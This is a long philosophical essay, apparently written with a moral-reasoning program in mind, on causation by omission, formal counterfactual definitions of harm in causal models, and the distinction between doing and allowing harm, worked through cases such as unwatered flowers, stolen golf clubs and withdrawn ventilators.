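Halpern and Hitchcock model the case with one neighbour. Let *H* be 1 if the weather is hot, *W* be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and *D* be 1 if they die. Their equation is *D* = *H* × (1 − *W*). With a variable *S* for the stranger, it becomes:

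*D* = *H* × (1 − *W*) × (1 − *S*)

In the actual case *H* = 1, *W* = 0 and *S* = 0, so *D* = 1. Setting either *W* or *S* to 1 makes *D* equal 0, so both omissions are but-for causes. Exchanging *W* and *S* leaves the equation unchanged, so no calculation on the equation can distinguish the neighbour from the stranger. A modeller could leave *S* out, but the model would then give the right answer only because the modeller had already decided that the stranger was irrelevant.

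Von Wright's account of ability does not help much. It excludes anyone who could not have reached the garden, but the stranger could have driven there, as could everyone else in the region. Requiring a decision not to water would exclude the stranger, but it would also exclude a neighbour who forgot.

### Normality orderings

Halpern and Hitchcock add a second input to the model, an ordering of possible worlds by how normal they are. A world is an assignment of values to the variables, and the ordering may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. To show that something is a cause, one must find a witness, a world in which changing the candidate cause removes the effect. Halpern and Hitchcock require the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. If several candidates meet this requirement, the one with the most normal witness is the best cause.

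Four worlds matter for the flowers. In Actual, the weather is hot and nobody waters them. In Cool, the weather is cool and nobody waters them. In Neighbour and Stranger, the weather is hot and the person named waters them. Halpern and Hitchcock list four positions on causation by omission and give an ordering for each. Extended to include the stranger, the orderings are as follows, where ≻ means "more normal than", ≽ "at least as normal as" and ≡ "equally normal":

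| Position | Defenders | Ordering | Neighbour's omission | Stranger's omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No omission is a cause | Beebee, Moore | Cool ≻ Actual ≻ Neighbour and Actual ≻ Stranger | not a cause | not a cause |
| All such omissions are causes | Lewis, Schaffer | Cool ≡ Neighbour ≡ Stranger ≽ Actual | a cause | a cause |
| Omissions are second-class causes | Dowe, Hall | Cool ≻ Neighbour ≡ Stranger ≽ Actual | a lesser cause than the heat | a lesser cause than the heat |
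| It depends on what one was supposed to do | McGrath | Cool ≻ Actual and Neighbour ≻ Actual ≻ Stranger | a cause | not a cause |

The heat is a cause in every row, because Cool is always at least as normal as Actual.

One way to order worlds by normality is to give each variable a default value. A world is more normal than another if some of its variables are closer to their defaults and none is further away. The "no omission" row follows if 0 is the default for *H*, *W* and *S*, making absences always normal. This requires a clear line between acting and not acting, which is sometimes hard to find. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or merely omitted to breathe. The row for McGrath's position follows if the neighbour's promise makes 1 the default for *W* and the default for *S* is 0.

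Since the method can reproduce all four positions, it is not evidence for any of them. Halpern and Hitchcock present it as a flexible framework and leave open which ordering is right. They add that people can give reasons for or against an ordering, as a lawyer must when arguing that a defendant caused harm. The method is useful for a program because it makes the disputed assumption a separate input, so two users who disagree about the stranger can still agree on the equation.

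They also respond to the worry that this makes causation subjective. In their view, the equations describe an objective causal structure, and norms affect only which factors people pick out as the actual causes of a particular event. But blame usually relies on actual causation, so a moral program cannot use the objective structure alone.

### McGrath's dilemma

In McGrath's version of the case, Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, in Australia, has never heard of the plant and doesn't water it either. McGrath sets out a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, or far more of them are causes than people ordinarily suppose. If Barry's omission is a cause and Carlos's is not, some difference between them must explain why. The obvious candidate is Barry's promise, but it is hard to see how a promise could affect what kills a plant.

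If omissions are never causes, Barry's failure was not a cause of the death. The philosopher Helen Beebee accepts this. She argues that Barry's omission helps to explain the death, and that people who call it a cause are mistaking explanation for causation. McGrath replies that Carlos's omission explains the death equally well on Beebee's account, so people should also mistake his omission for a cause, and they do not.

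Legal theorists face a similar choice. Andrew Simester holds that omissions can cause outcomes. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should treat omissions as causes rather than as an independent ground for holding people responsible for results. A program could also treat omissions as an independent ground. Its causal model would then need no norms for omissions, but its rule for responsibility would have to specify whose omissions matter.

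Counting every omission as a cause makes Carlos a cause of the plant's death, along with nearly everyone else alive. David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett defend this by saying that "Carlos's not watering the plant caused its death" is true but usually not worth mentioning. McGrath objects that people think the claim is false. Alice would sincerely deny it if asked, and explaining that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it is unlikely to change her mind.

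This objection is strong only if ordinary judgements are a good guide to causation. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) found in *Cause by Omission and Norm* that these judgements seem to follow the pattern McGrath describes. Someone who thinks of causation as a physical relation may still think the judgements are mistaken.

McGrath tries to escape the dilemma by finding a rule that counts Barry's omission and leaves out Carlos's. She rejects three candidates:

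- **The nearest rescue.** An omission is a cause if the omitted act is what would have saved the plant, had anything saved it. But suppose Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water plants because he wants them to die. Alice's neighbour Andrew almost walked past her window, and if he had, he would have seen the plant drooping and watered it. Andrew's watering was the nearest rescue, yet Larry's omission still seems to be a cause.
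- **Moral duty.** An alarm clock that fails to ring can cause someone to be late, and alarm clocks have no duties.
- **Reasonable expectation.** Larry could plant false evidence that Iris will water the plant. Everyone would then reasonably expect her to do it, but her omission is not a cause.

McGrath's own proposal uses what is "normal", meaning what is supposed to happen by some standard in force. People are supposed to keep promises, clocks to ring and hearts to pump blood. An omission causes an effect if it would have been normal for the omitted event to prevent that effect, or to prevent something else that led to it. Barry's watering meets this condition, but Carlos's does not. This makes causation by omission depend on norms, which McGrath accepts.

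*Absence and Abnormality* presents a different objection, based on double prevention, in which one thing prevents another that would have prevented the outcome. In many guns, for example, pulling the trigger removes a catch that was holding back a spring. The absence of the catch seems to help cause the shot, even though the trigger is supposed to remove it. Cases like this suggest that abnormality may be the wrong test for absences in general, even if it works for broken promises.

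### Normality as frequency

Someone who wants to keep norms out can best reply by reading "normal" statistically. Suppose that 95% of people who promise to water a neighbour's flowers do so, while almost nobody waters a stranger's flowers two hours away. These frequencies give the same defaults as before, 1 for *W* and 0 for *S*.

Frequencies also explain cases in which nobody has a duty. McGrath describes Alan, who hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant. One week he forgets, and the plant dies. He had no duty to water it, but his omission still seems to be a cause of its death because it broke a regular pattern. The same approach explains why people say that a match caused a fire and do not mention the oxygen, which is almost always present. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that people might well name oxygen as a cause if the fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that normally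 contains none.

Now suppose that the neighbour has promised every summer for ten years to water the flowers and has forgotten nine times. Because she has broken her promise so often, not watering is normal by her own record, so Actual is more normal than Neighbour and her omission is not a cause of the flowers' death. If a reliable neighbour had forgotten once, her omission would have been a cause.

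Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar case, which the philosopher Jonathan Livengood put to them. They suspect that an unreliable neighbour may be no less morally culpable, but that people may see her as less of a cause because they assign some causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing her. That explanation is plausible if the homeowner knew about her record, but not if the homeowner had just moved in and did not know about it.

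A defender of frequencies can compare the neighbour with everyone who makes such promises, instead of with her own past. Watering is then normal again, so her omission counts as a cause. But the neighbour belongs to many groups, including people who promise, people who usually forget and people on her street, and the frequencies do not determine which group to use. Her own record would be better for predicting what she will do. The group of people who promise seems right because her promise committed her to watering the flowers, and that reason appeals to a norm. Using that group also gives the wrong answer in a town where most people break such promises, because no broken promise there would count as a cause of a plant's death.

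The defender could accept these results and say that the neighbour is to blame without being a cause. Causation by omission would then be descriptive, but it would no longer show whose omissions led to the harm. A program would need another way to connect the neighbour to the dead flowers.

Another option is to treat the norm as a fact. An anthropologist can report that a community expects people to keep promises without agreeing that they should. A program could likewise compute that the neighbour's omission is a cause *relative to the rules of promising*, much as agency may be relative to a frame. The stranger's omission would also be a cause relative to the rules of a sect that expects everyone to water every flower. Both results follow from descriptive inputs, but someone still has to decide which rules matter when assigning blame.

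## Harm

A causal model can show that flowers died because a neighbour did not water them, but not whether their death was bad for the homeowner. To calculate harm, a program also needs a measure of how well off each person is, and something to compare the actual situation with. Fritzsche and Unruh (2026), in *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics*, distinguish three accounts of what it is to suffer harm:

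- Counterfactual: the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- Temporal: the person is worse off than before.
- Non-comparative: the person is badly off, whatever the alternatives.

If Ana punches Bob and his eye swells, this counts as harm on all three accounts. But each account fails to count a different case as harm. If Celia would have given Bob the same punch anyway, he is no worse off than he would have been. If medication that Ana gave him before he was born leaves him in pain, there was no earlier time when he was better off. If a punch slightly weakens his excellent eyesight, he still sees better than most people and is not badly off. Fritzsche and Unruh do not think these cases are decisive, but they see no sign of a consensus.

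### The counterfactual comparative account

Most formal work starts from the counterfactual account. In Hanna's version (2015, *Harm*), an event harms someone overall if and only if that person fares better in the closest possible world without it. A painful operation that leaves someone better off on balance therefore does not harm them overall.

In a causal model, an intervention takes the place of the closest possible world. Let *a* be the actual action and *a*′ the alternative, and let *U*(*a*) be the person's utility, a number for how well off they are, when the agent does *a*. Then:

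harm = *U*(*a*′) − *U*(*a*)

A negative result is a benefit. In Switch, suppose each worker has utility 1 if alive and 0 if dead. Pulling the lever harms the lone worker by 1 and benefits each of the five by 1. Under the formula, leaving the lever alone harms each of the five by 1.

### Golf clubs and thieves

Three kinds of case cause trouble for this formula.

**Omission.** Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob's utility would be 1 with the clubs and is 0 without them, so the formula gives a harm of 1 − 0 = 1. But most people would say that Alice merely failed to benefit him.

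In a case of preemption, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before another thief, Eve, would have stolen them. Let *A* be 1 if Alice steals the clubs and *E* be 1 if Eve does, with *E* = 1 − *A*. Bob's actual utility is 0. If we set *A* to 0, *E* becomes 1 and his utility is still 0. The harm is therefore 0 − 0 = 0, even though Alice robbed him.

Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1. Eve was about to steal both dollars, but she gives up because Alice's theft puts Bob on his guard. Bob is left with $1 instead of $0. If his utility is the number of dollars he has left, the harm Alice does him is 0 − 1 = −1, so she has benefited him.

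In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare this last case with another that has the same equations. Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. Suppose Bob's utility is 2 if he survives, 1 if he dies painlessly and 0 if he dies under torture. The formula again gives −1, but here many people would agree that Alice did not harm Bob. Since the equations and utilities are the same in both cases, a definition needs some further input to distinguish them.

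The philosopher Ben Bradley thought omission and preemption defeat the counterfactual account of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes his conclusion that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" which philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern think causal models can rescue the concept, as do Richens and colleagues.

### Comparison with a default action

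Richens and colleagues compare the actual action with a default action, *d*, which the modeller supplies. When there is no uncertainty, their definition comes to:

harm = max(0, *U*(*d*) − *U*(*a*))

If Alice's default is to keep her golf clubs, keeping them is compared with itself, so the harm is 0. Now suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. Richens and colleagues would make handing them over the default, so the harm of keeping them is 1.

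A default action does not solve the preemption problem by itself. If Alice's default is not to steal, Eve still steals the clubs in the comparison, so the harm is still 0. Richens and colleagues let the modeller exclude some causal paths. To exclude the path from Alice's theft to Eve's decision, the modeller keeps Eve's behaviour as it actually was. Eve did not steal, so if Alice does not steal either, Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is 1. They call this the *direct* harm, as opposed to the *total* harm along all paths.

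In the case of the stolen dollar, the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1, because Bob would have kept $2 if neither woman had stolen from him. The shooting also has a direct harm of 1, but Richens and colleagues say the relevant measure there is total harm, which is 0. Their reason is that Alice fired because of what Eve would otherwise have done. That reason depends on Alice's purpose, which is not in the equations.

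### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which allows some actual facts to stay fixed while the action changes. They also add a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action *a* with outcome *o* harms a person if:

1. The person's utility in *o* is below the default utility.
2. There is an alternative action *a*′ and a better outcome *o*′ such that doing *a* rather than *a*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′.

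The harm is *strict* if a third condition also holds:

3. If the agent had done *a*′, with no other facts held fixed, the person would have been at least as well off as in *o*.

If the default utility is that of having no golf clubs, the first condition fails and Alice does not harm Bob by keeping hers. If Bob were her caddy and she had bought him clubs every season, a higher default would be plausible and the same omission would harm him. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in a country where they do not.

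Suppose Alice robs Bob before Eve can. If we hold fixed that Eve did not steal, Alice's theft is a cause of Bob's loss, so both conditions hold. The theft of $1 is a harm but not a strict harm, because without it Bob would have had nothing. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that hits a fence to avoid a worse crash with a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer says the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, so the injured driver suffered harm but not strict harm. The driver says the car could also have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided any injury. If he is right, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict.

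The definitions give these results, with each one's extra input in brackets:

| Case | Counterfactual account | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her golf clubs | harm of 1 | no harm (default: keep them) | no harm (default utility 0) |
| The clerk keeps clubs Bob has paid for | harm of 1 | harm of 1 (default: hand them over) | strict harm (default utility 1) |
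| Alice steals Bob's clubs before Eve can | no harm | direct harm 1, total harm 0 (default: do not steal) | strict harm (default utility 1) |
| Alice steals $1 before Eve can steal $2 | benefit of 1 | direct harm 1, total harm 0 (default: do not steal) | harm, not strict (default utility 2) |
| Alice shoots Bob before Eve can torture him | benefit of 1 | direct harm 1, total harm 0 (default: do not shoot) | harm, not strict (default utility 2), or no harm (default utility 1) |

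In the last row, Beckers and colleagues can avoid finding harm by lowering the default utility. They likewise treat disagreement about whether euthanasia harms a person in great pain as disagreement about the default.

### Where the two definitions disagree

Richens and colleagues argue that Beckers and colleagues' rival definition implies harm where there is none. In one of their examples, a soldier is drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter fires. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved the soldier. But the definition implies that the officer harmed him, because a rescue would have saved him if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The harm even counts as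 strict, since the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had attempted the rescue.

But the preemption case depends on the same manoeuvre. To find that Alice harmed Bob, Richens and colleagues hold fixed that Eve did not steal, even though Eve would have stolen if Alice had not. They do not hold the first sharpshooter's behaviour fixed in the same way. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose paths can tailor the result, and they ask for a principle for choosing. Richens and colleagues reply that the choice of paths is part of the question, as it is when researchers measure the effect of a drug. This is a fair answer for a researcher who knows which question to ask, but a program would need a rule for choosing the paths.

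A single default utility can also count too many people as causing harm. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs and Eve then robs Bob. Eve would have left Bob alone if he had been holding a club. For Eve to count as harming Bob, the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But then Alice also counts as harming him, because giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. Using a default action instead avoids this result, since Alice and Eve can each have their own default action.

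Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to measuring harm against a default action. A doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline and need not be the morally preferable action, so this case should be compared with no treatment. But they use the standard treatment as the default when a doctor neglects to give it. The right baseline therefore depends on what someone wants to know.

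### Degrees of harm

Richens and colleagues measure expected harm by averaging over the ways a person might respond to an action. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, because half of the patients Treatment 1 does not cure recover anyway.

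If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody. Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients (0.2 × 0.5) whom it kills but who would otherwise have recovered. Richens and colleagues propose that a program should maximise expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ sets how averse to harm the program should be. With any λ above 0, the program would choose Treatment 1.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define the amount of harm relative to an alternative outcome *o*′ as:

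max(0, min(default utility, *U*(*o*′)) − *U*(*o*))

The total harm is the largest such value among the alternatives that satisfy the causal condition. Suppose a diner owes $100 for a meal at a restaurant that takes tips only in cash, and she has only $5 with her in cash. The customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have left more than $5.

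Beckers and colleagues calculate harm rates for the two treatments, taking the utility of being cured as the default. Treatment 2 kills 20% of people, and all of these deaths count as harm, including those of people whom the disease would have killed, so its harm rate is 20%. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of people to die, and 80% of those would have survived with Treatment 2, so its harm rate is 16%. The calculation assumes that people's responses to the two treatments are independent.

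Beckers and colleagues also object that, under Richens and colleagues' default, treating nobody is harmless and therefore preferable to Treatment 2. That would follow if the aim were only to minimise harm. But under Richens and colleagues' rule, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3.

Two further proposals in *Quantifying Harm* distinguish harm from a simple loss of utility. One replaces the default utility with a range, so an ordinary birthday present neither harms nor benefits a child, but an unusually expensive one does benefit the child. The other adds a penalty when a policy's harms fall disproportionately on an identifiable group, because a sum of individual harms doesn't show who suffers them. The modeller has to list the groups in advance.

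### Recent objections

Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm*, show that comparing treatments two at a time can lead in a circle. They imagine six outcomes for tuberculosis, ranked from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects:

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
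| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever more patients would gain than lose could end up with a worse treatment than the one she started with. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which cannot rank treatments in a circle.

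Their objection applies to measures that count how many people an action harms but ignore how badly each person is harmed. Richens and colleagues' measure includes the size of the loss. With one fixed default, it also gives each treatment a single score, so its rankings cannot be circular. They can become circular if each newly adopted treatment becomes the default for the next comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both a harm rate and a harm value for pairs of actions, but concentrates on the rate.

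Another objection is that there may be no fact about how the victim would otherwise have fared. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper in which Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better off. Peet and Pitcovski raised a related problem in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (2022). If physical processes are as chancy as current physics suggests, the standard approach to counterfactuals implies that the same event could range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.

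Causal models avoid the problem in practice because the modeller writes down what would have happened. When that depends on chance, *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) treats harm as the probability that the action turns out badly and the default would have turned out well. For a person with a 20% chance of dying if treated and a 50% chance of recovering if not, this probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. But someone who accepts Wingårdh's argument can still ask what makes the modeller's equations or probabilities correct.

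### Well-being and the default

Both definitions take a utility function as given. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected. Beckers and colleagues usually do the same, but suggest that a parent's view may be the right one to use when deciding whether a child is harmed by not getting ice cream. What someone prefers is a descriptive fact, but the claim that they are better off when they get it is a judgement about what is good for them.

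The default is also an input, and neither group gives a general method for choosing it. In the golf club case, Richens and colleagues say the problem depends on Alice having no obligation to give Bob the clubs. If the default always depends on what people owe each other, harm is a normative concept.

Several philosophers propose baselines that do not mention obligations. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, compares what an agent did with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the person. *The worse than nothing account of harm* (2025) notes that Immerman leaves open exactly what "doing nothing" means. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, uses the person's earlier condition as the baseline, so an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. This baseline handles the main cases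 well, since Bob is no worse off than before if Alice keeps her own clubs, but he is worse off if she steals his clubs or his dollar.

The clerk's case is harder for both. She does nothing to Bob when she keeps the clubs he has paid for, and he had no clubs a moment earlier either. A defender of Zhou's baseline could say that Bob has lost a right to the clubs that he had before. But that right is just the clerk's obligation to give them to him, so this reply makes harm depend on what she owes him. The defender could instead say that the clerk wrongs Bob without harming him, which keeps harm descriptive but narrows the concept.

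Another option is to do without a default. According to Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, the philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts only comparative statements, such as that an act is worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. Eggleston defends the ordinary notion of harm against him. A program could calculate all of Norcross's comparisons from the equations and utilities, but it could not apply a rule such as "do no harm" until someone chose which comparison counts.

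The modeller could also write a rule that makes delivery the default whenever a customer has paid. Payment is a plain fact, so the program could check for it without determining what the clerk owes Bob. But the modeller would have chosen this rule because payment creates an obligation. Tahzib argues in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle* that a principle against harm is shorthand for a wider normative theory and does not itself explain people's rights and duties. This seems right about the clerk, because if the program classifies her omission as harmful only because she owed Bob the clubs, the harm cannot also explain why she owed them.

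## Doing harm and allowing harm

The counterfactual account of harm assigns the same amount of harm to a man who drowns a child and a man who watches a child drown when he could have saved her. Most people would say that only the first man killed anyone. Many also accept the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. In an example from Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a rescuer rushing two badly injured men to hospital may drive past a third man trapped in the path of a boulder. But if the boulder is blocking the road, the rescuer may not push it onto the trapped man to get through.

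A program that applied the doctrine would first have to classify what the agent did as doing or allowing harm. Checking whether the agent acted or omitted to act would sometimes give the wrong answer. A doctor who switches off a ventilator acts, but many people would say she lets the patient die of his illness. English law takes a similar view. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords allowed doctors to stop treating Anthony Bland, who had been in a persistent vegetative state for more than three years and was fed through a tube. According to The Independent's *Withdrawing patient's treatment is lawful*, the judges held that stopping life support in such a case is an omission, even though someone has to move to do it. People can also do harm by staying away. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled.

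The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* also warns against confusing the distinction between doing and allowing harm with other distinctions. It differs from the distinction between intended and unintended harm, since a driver who does not notice a pedestrian may kill her without intending to, while someone who wants a child's fortune may intentionally let the child drown. Doing harm does not require guaranteeing it, although stit would require this, because a poisoner kills her victim even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. The distinction also differs from that between wrong and permissible conduct, since killing in self-defence can be permissible and letting one's own child starve is not. The doctrine would be trivially true if killing were worse than letting die by definition.

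### Starting a sequence and failing to stop one

Four cases show how the main analyses differ. In Push, a man pushes a parked van, which rolls down a hill and kills a woman. In Rolling, the van is already moving, and the man could stop it by putting a rock in its path but does not. In Doctor, a patient cannot breathe without a ventilator that belongs to the hospital. The doctor who connected him to it switches it off with the hospital's authority, and the patient dies. In Intruder, a stranger walks in and switches off the ventilator instead. The usual verdicts are that the man in Push and the intruder do harm, while the man in Rolling and the doctor allow it.

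Foot finds the sequence of events that led to the harm and asks how the agent is related to it. An agent who *initiates* the sequence, or *sustains* it when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. An agent who *enables* it by removing an obstacle, or *forbears to prevent* it, allows harm. The man in Push initiates a sequence and the man in Rolling forbears to prevent one. The doctor removes an obstacle to the patient's death, so she allows it. On the usual reading of Foot, however, the intruder also allows it. The same reading has trouble with the guns discussed earlier, whose triggers work by removing a catch.

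It is also unclear when a sequence counts as the agent's own. Warren Quinn imagines a man who regularly refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour freezes to death. The man allows this death, although the neighbour was in no obvious danger before he left. Woollard concludes that the sequence has to be suitably independent of the agent's choice, but does not have to exist before it. This independence cannot be causal, because the neighbour would have lived if the man had stayed. Foot does not explain what other kind it could be.

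Quinn's own procedure is to find the agent's contribution that most directly explains the harm. The agent does harm if that contribution is an action and allows harm if it is an inaction. The rescuer who drives past the trapped man is doing something, but her driving explains his death only by explaining why she did not help him, so her most direct contribution is an inaction. The doctor and the intruder both contribute by pressing a switch, so both do harm. Quinn thought his account might need amendments to handle cases of withdrawing aid, but he never supplied them.

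Quinn makes one exception, which requires information about the agent's purposes. A passenger could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says that the passenger kills the person, because the train is acting on his behalf. If he had some other reason for not stopping it and would not have minded someone else doing so, he would only be letting the person die. Quinn does not define the difference between an action and an inaction, which is a larger problem for a program because the user has to label each contribution by hand.

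### Removing the agent

Another method is to check whether the harm would have happened without the agent. If so, the agent allowed it, and if not, the agent did it. This test is easy to run on a causal model once the modeller has specified what "without the agent" means.

One version, which Shelly Kagan considers, supposes that the agent had never existed. It gives the usual verdict in all four cases, but in Doctor only because the doctor happened to be the one who connected the patient. Without her, nobody would have connected him, and he would have died sooner. If a colleague had connected him, he would still be on the ventilator if she had never existed, so switching it off would count as doing harm. Kagan's own counterexample is a king who refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited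 the throne and had plenty to eat, so the test implies that the king killed him.

Alan Donagan proposed a version in which the agent is still present but does not act at the relevant moment, perhaps because he is asleep. It classifies the king correctly, since his brother would still have starved. But the ventilator would have kept running if the doctor had been asleep, so on this version she does harm.

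Frances Howard-Snyder's case of two assassins is a counterexample to both versions. Sassan shoots Victor dead. Baxter, who is watching, would have shot Victor if Sassan had hesitated. Victor would have died even if Sassan had not shot him, so the test implies that Sassan merely allowed his death. The case has the same structure as Suzy and Billy's rocks, where the actual cause is hard to detect because a backup would have produced the same outcome.

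Woollard suggests applying the test to the agent's conduct instead of the harm. If Sassan did not exist, it would be false that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. If he instead stands by while Baxter shoots, his contribution is an inaction, because it would still be true that Sassan did not stop Baxter if Sassan did not exist. This gives Quinn the definition he lacked. A program could use a definition of actual causation to find the relevant fact about Sassan's conduct and then apply the test to it, but it would still classify the doctor and the intruder alike.

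### Bennett's count of movements

In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) wanted to distinguish doing harm from allowing it in non-moral terms, so that he could then ask whether the distinction matters morally. He separates what happens because a person did something from what happens because the person did not do something. In *Positive and Negative Relevance*, Bennett (1983) gives the example of an open gate at a railway crossing. It may be open because someone opened it, or because someone who could have closed it did not. Bennett deliberately ignores whether that person had a duty to close it or knew that it was open. If the definition included knowledge, we could not compare the excuse "I didn't know" in cases of doing and cases of allowing.

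His test is based on all the ways the agent could have moved at the time, including keeping still. If only a small proportion of them would have led to the harm, the agent's relevance to it is *positive*, which corresponds roughly to doing harm. If a large proportion would have, the agent's relevance is *negative*, which corresponds roughly to allowing harm.

There are infinitely many possible movements of each kind, so simply counting them does not work. Bennett instead compares equally specific kinds of movement, such as those that cover equally narrow ranges of speed and direction. Suppose that the man with the van has 1,000 of these available. The figures might be:

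- In Push, 20 of the 1,000 would set the van rolling. The proportion that leads to the woman's death is 20/1,000 = 2%, so he does harm.
- In Rolling, 20 of the 1,000 would put the rock in the van's path. The other 980 leave her to die, so the proportion is 98% and he allows harm.

The exact numbers matter little, because most of the man's possible movements would not set the van rolling. For each one that would, a similar one would just miss the van, and he could also do hundreds of things that look nothing like pushing it. Bennett makes the same kind of argument about a man who kicks away a rock that would have stopped a vehicle.

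If 5 of 1,000 movements would press the ventilator's switch, the proportion is 0.5% for both the doctor and the intruder. Bennett accepts that his distinction differs from ordinary usage here. He thinks people say the doctor "lets" the patient die because they picture death as something that is trying to happen, and he sees nothing in the objective world matching this picture.

The best-known objection concerns keeping still. Henry is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he stays perfectly still, some dust will settle, complete an electric circuit and set off an explosion, which in Quinn's version kills a man called Bill. Any movement would keep the dust in the air. Only 1 of Henry's 1,000 options leads to Bill's death, so staying still counts as doing harm. If a motion detector controls the explosion instead, 999 options lead to Bill's death, so waving his arm counts as merely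 allowing harm. Both results seem wrong. Quinn adds that Henry may stay still in the dust if he has to do so to save five other people, but may not set off the detector to save them.

Bennett replies that keeping still normally belongs to the larger group of options, so people wrongly assume that it always counts as allowing. He also describes someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest. She will suffocate if he keeps still, but any movement would let her breathe. Keeping still does look like killing her here, but a simpler explanation than Bennett's is that his weight is crushing her. Nothing comparable connects Henry's body to the explosion.

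Sassan's case is a problem here too. If only 10 of his 1,000 options would stop Baxter in time, the other 990 end in Victor's death, so Sassan counts as merely allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard suggests asking instead how many options would have left the relevant fact about Sassan's behaviour true. Very few involve pulling the trigger, so he counts as doing harm. This change does not help with Henry's case, since only one of his options is staying still.

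### Who provided the barrier

None of these tests reliably separates the doctor from the intruder. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, looked for "empirical criteria" that would. Under his rule, an agent who removes a barrier protecting someone merely allows harm if the agent provided the barrier and it either still requires something from the agent or has not yet started to work. Otherwise, the agent does harm.

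In McMahan's main example, a person jumps from a burning building towards a safety net. If the firefighter who put the net there moves it to save two other people, he allows the jumper to die. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. McMahan also lets one person act on another's behalf, so a doctor can withdraw treatment that the hospital provides, but an intruder has no authority to do so.

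Samuel Rickless objects that the enemy's malice distorts people's judgement. Woollard answers with two cases in which the motive is the same. In both, a man takes a net from under the jumper to save his wife from another burning building. Woollard thinks he merely allows the jumper to die if the net is his own, but does harm if it is the jumper's.

It is harder to say what "providing" a barrier means. Suppose your accountant misunderstands you and is about to give 10% of your income to a starving village. You phone to stop the payment, and the villagers die. McMahan says that you allow their deaths, even though you did nothing to set up the aid. The aid counts as yours only because the money is yours. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, adds a version in which interest from your bank account has fed the village for over a year. She thinks that you merely allow harm if you withdraw the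 money, even though the aid is already working and needs no further action from you. Woollard's test is whether the aid uses resources that belong to you. Someone who disagrees about the bank account may feel that the villagers have acquired a claim to the income, which is also a view about entitlement.

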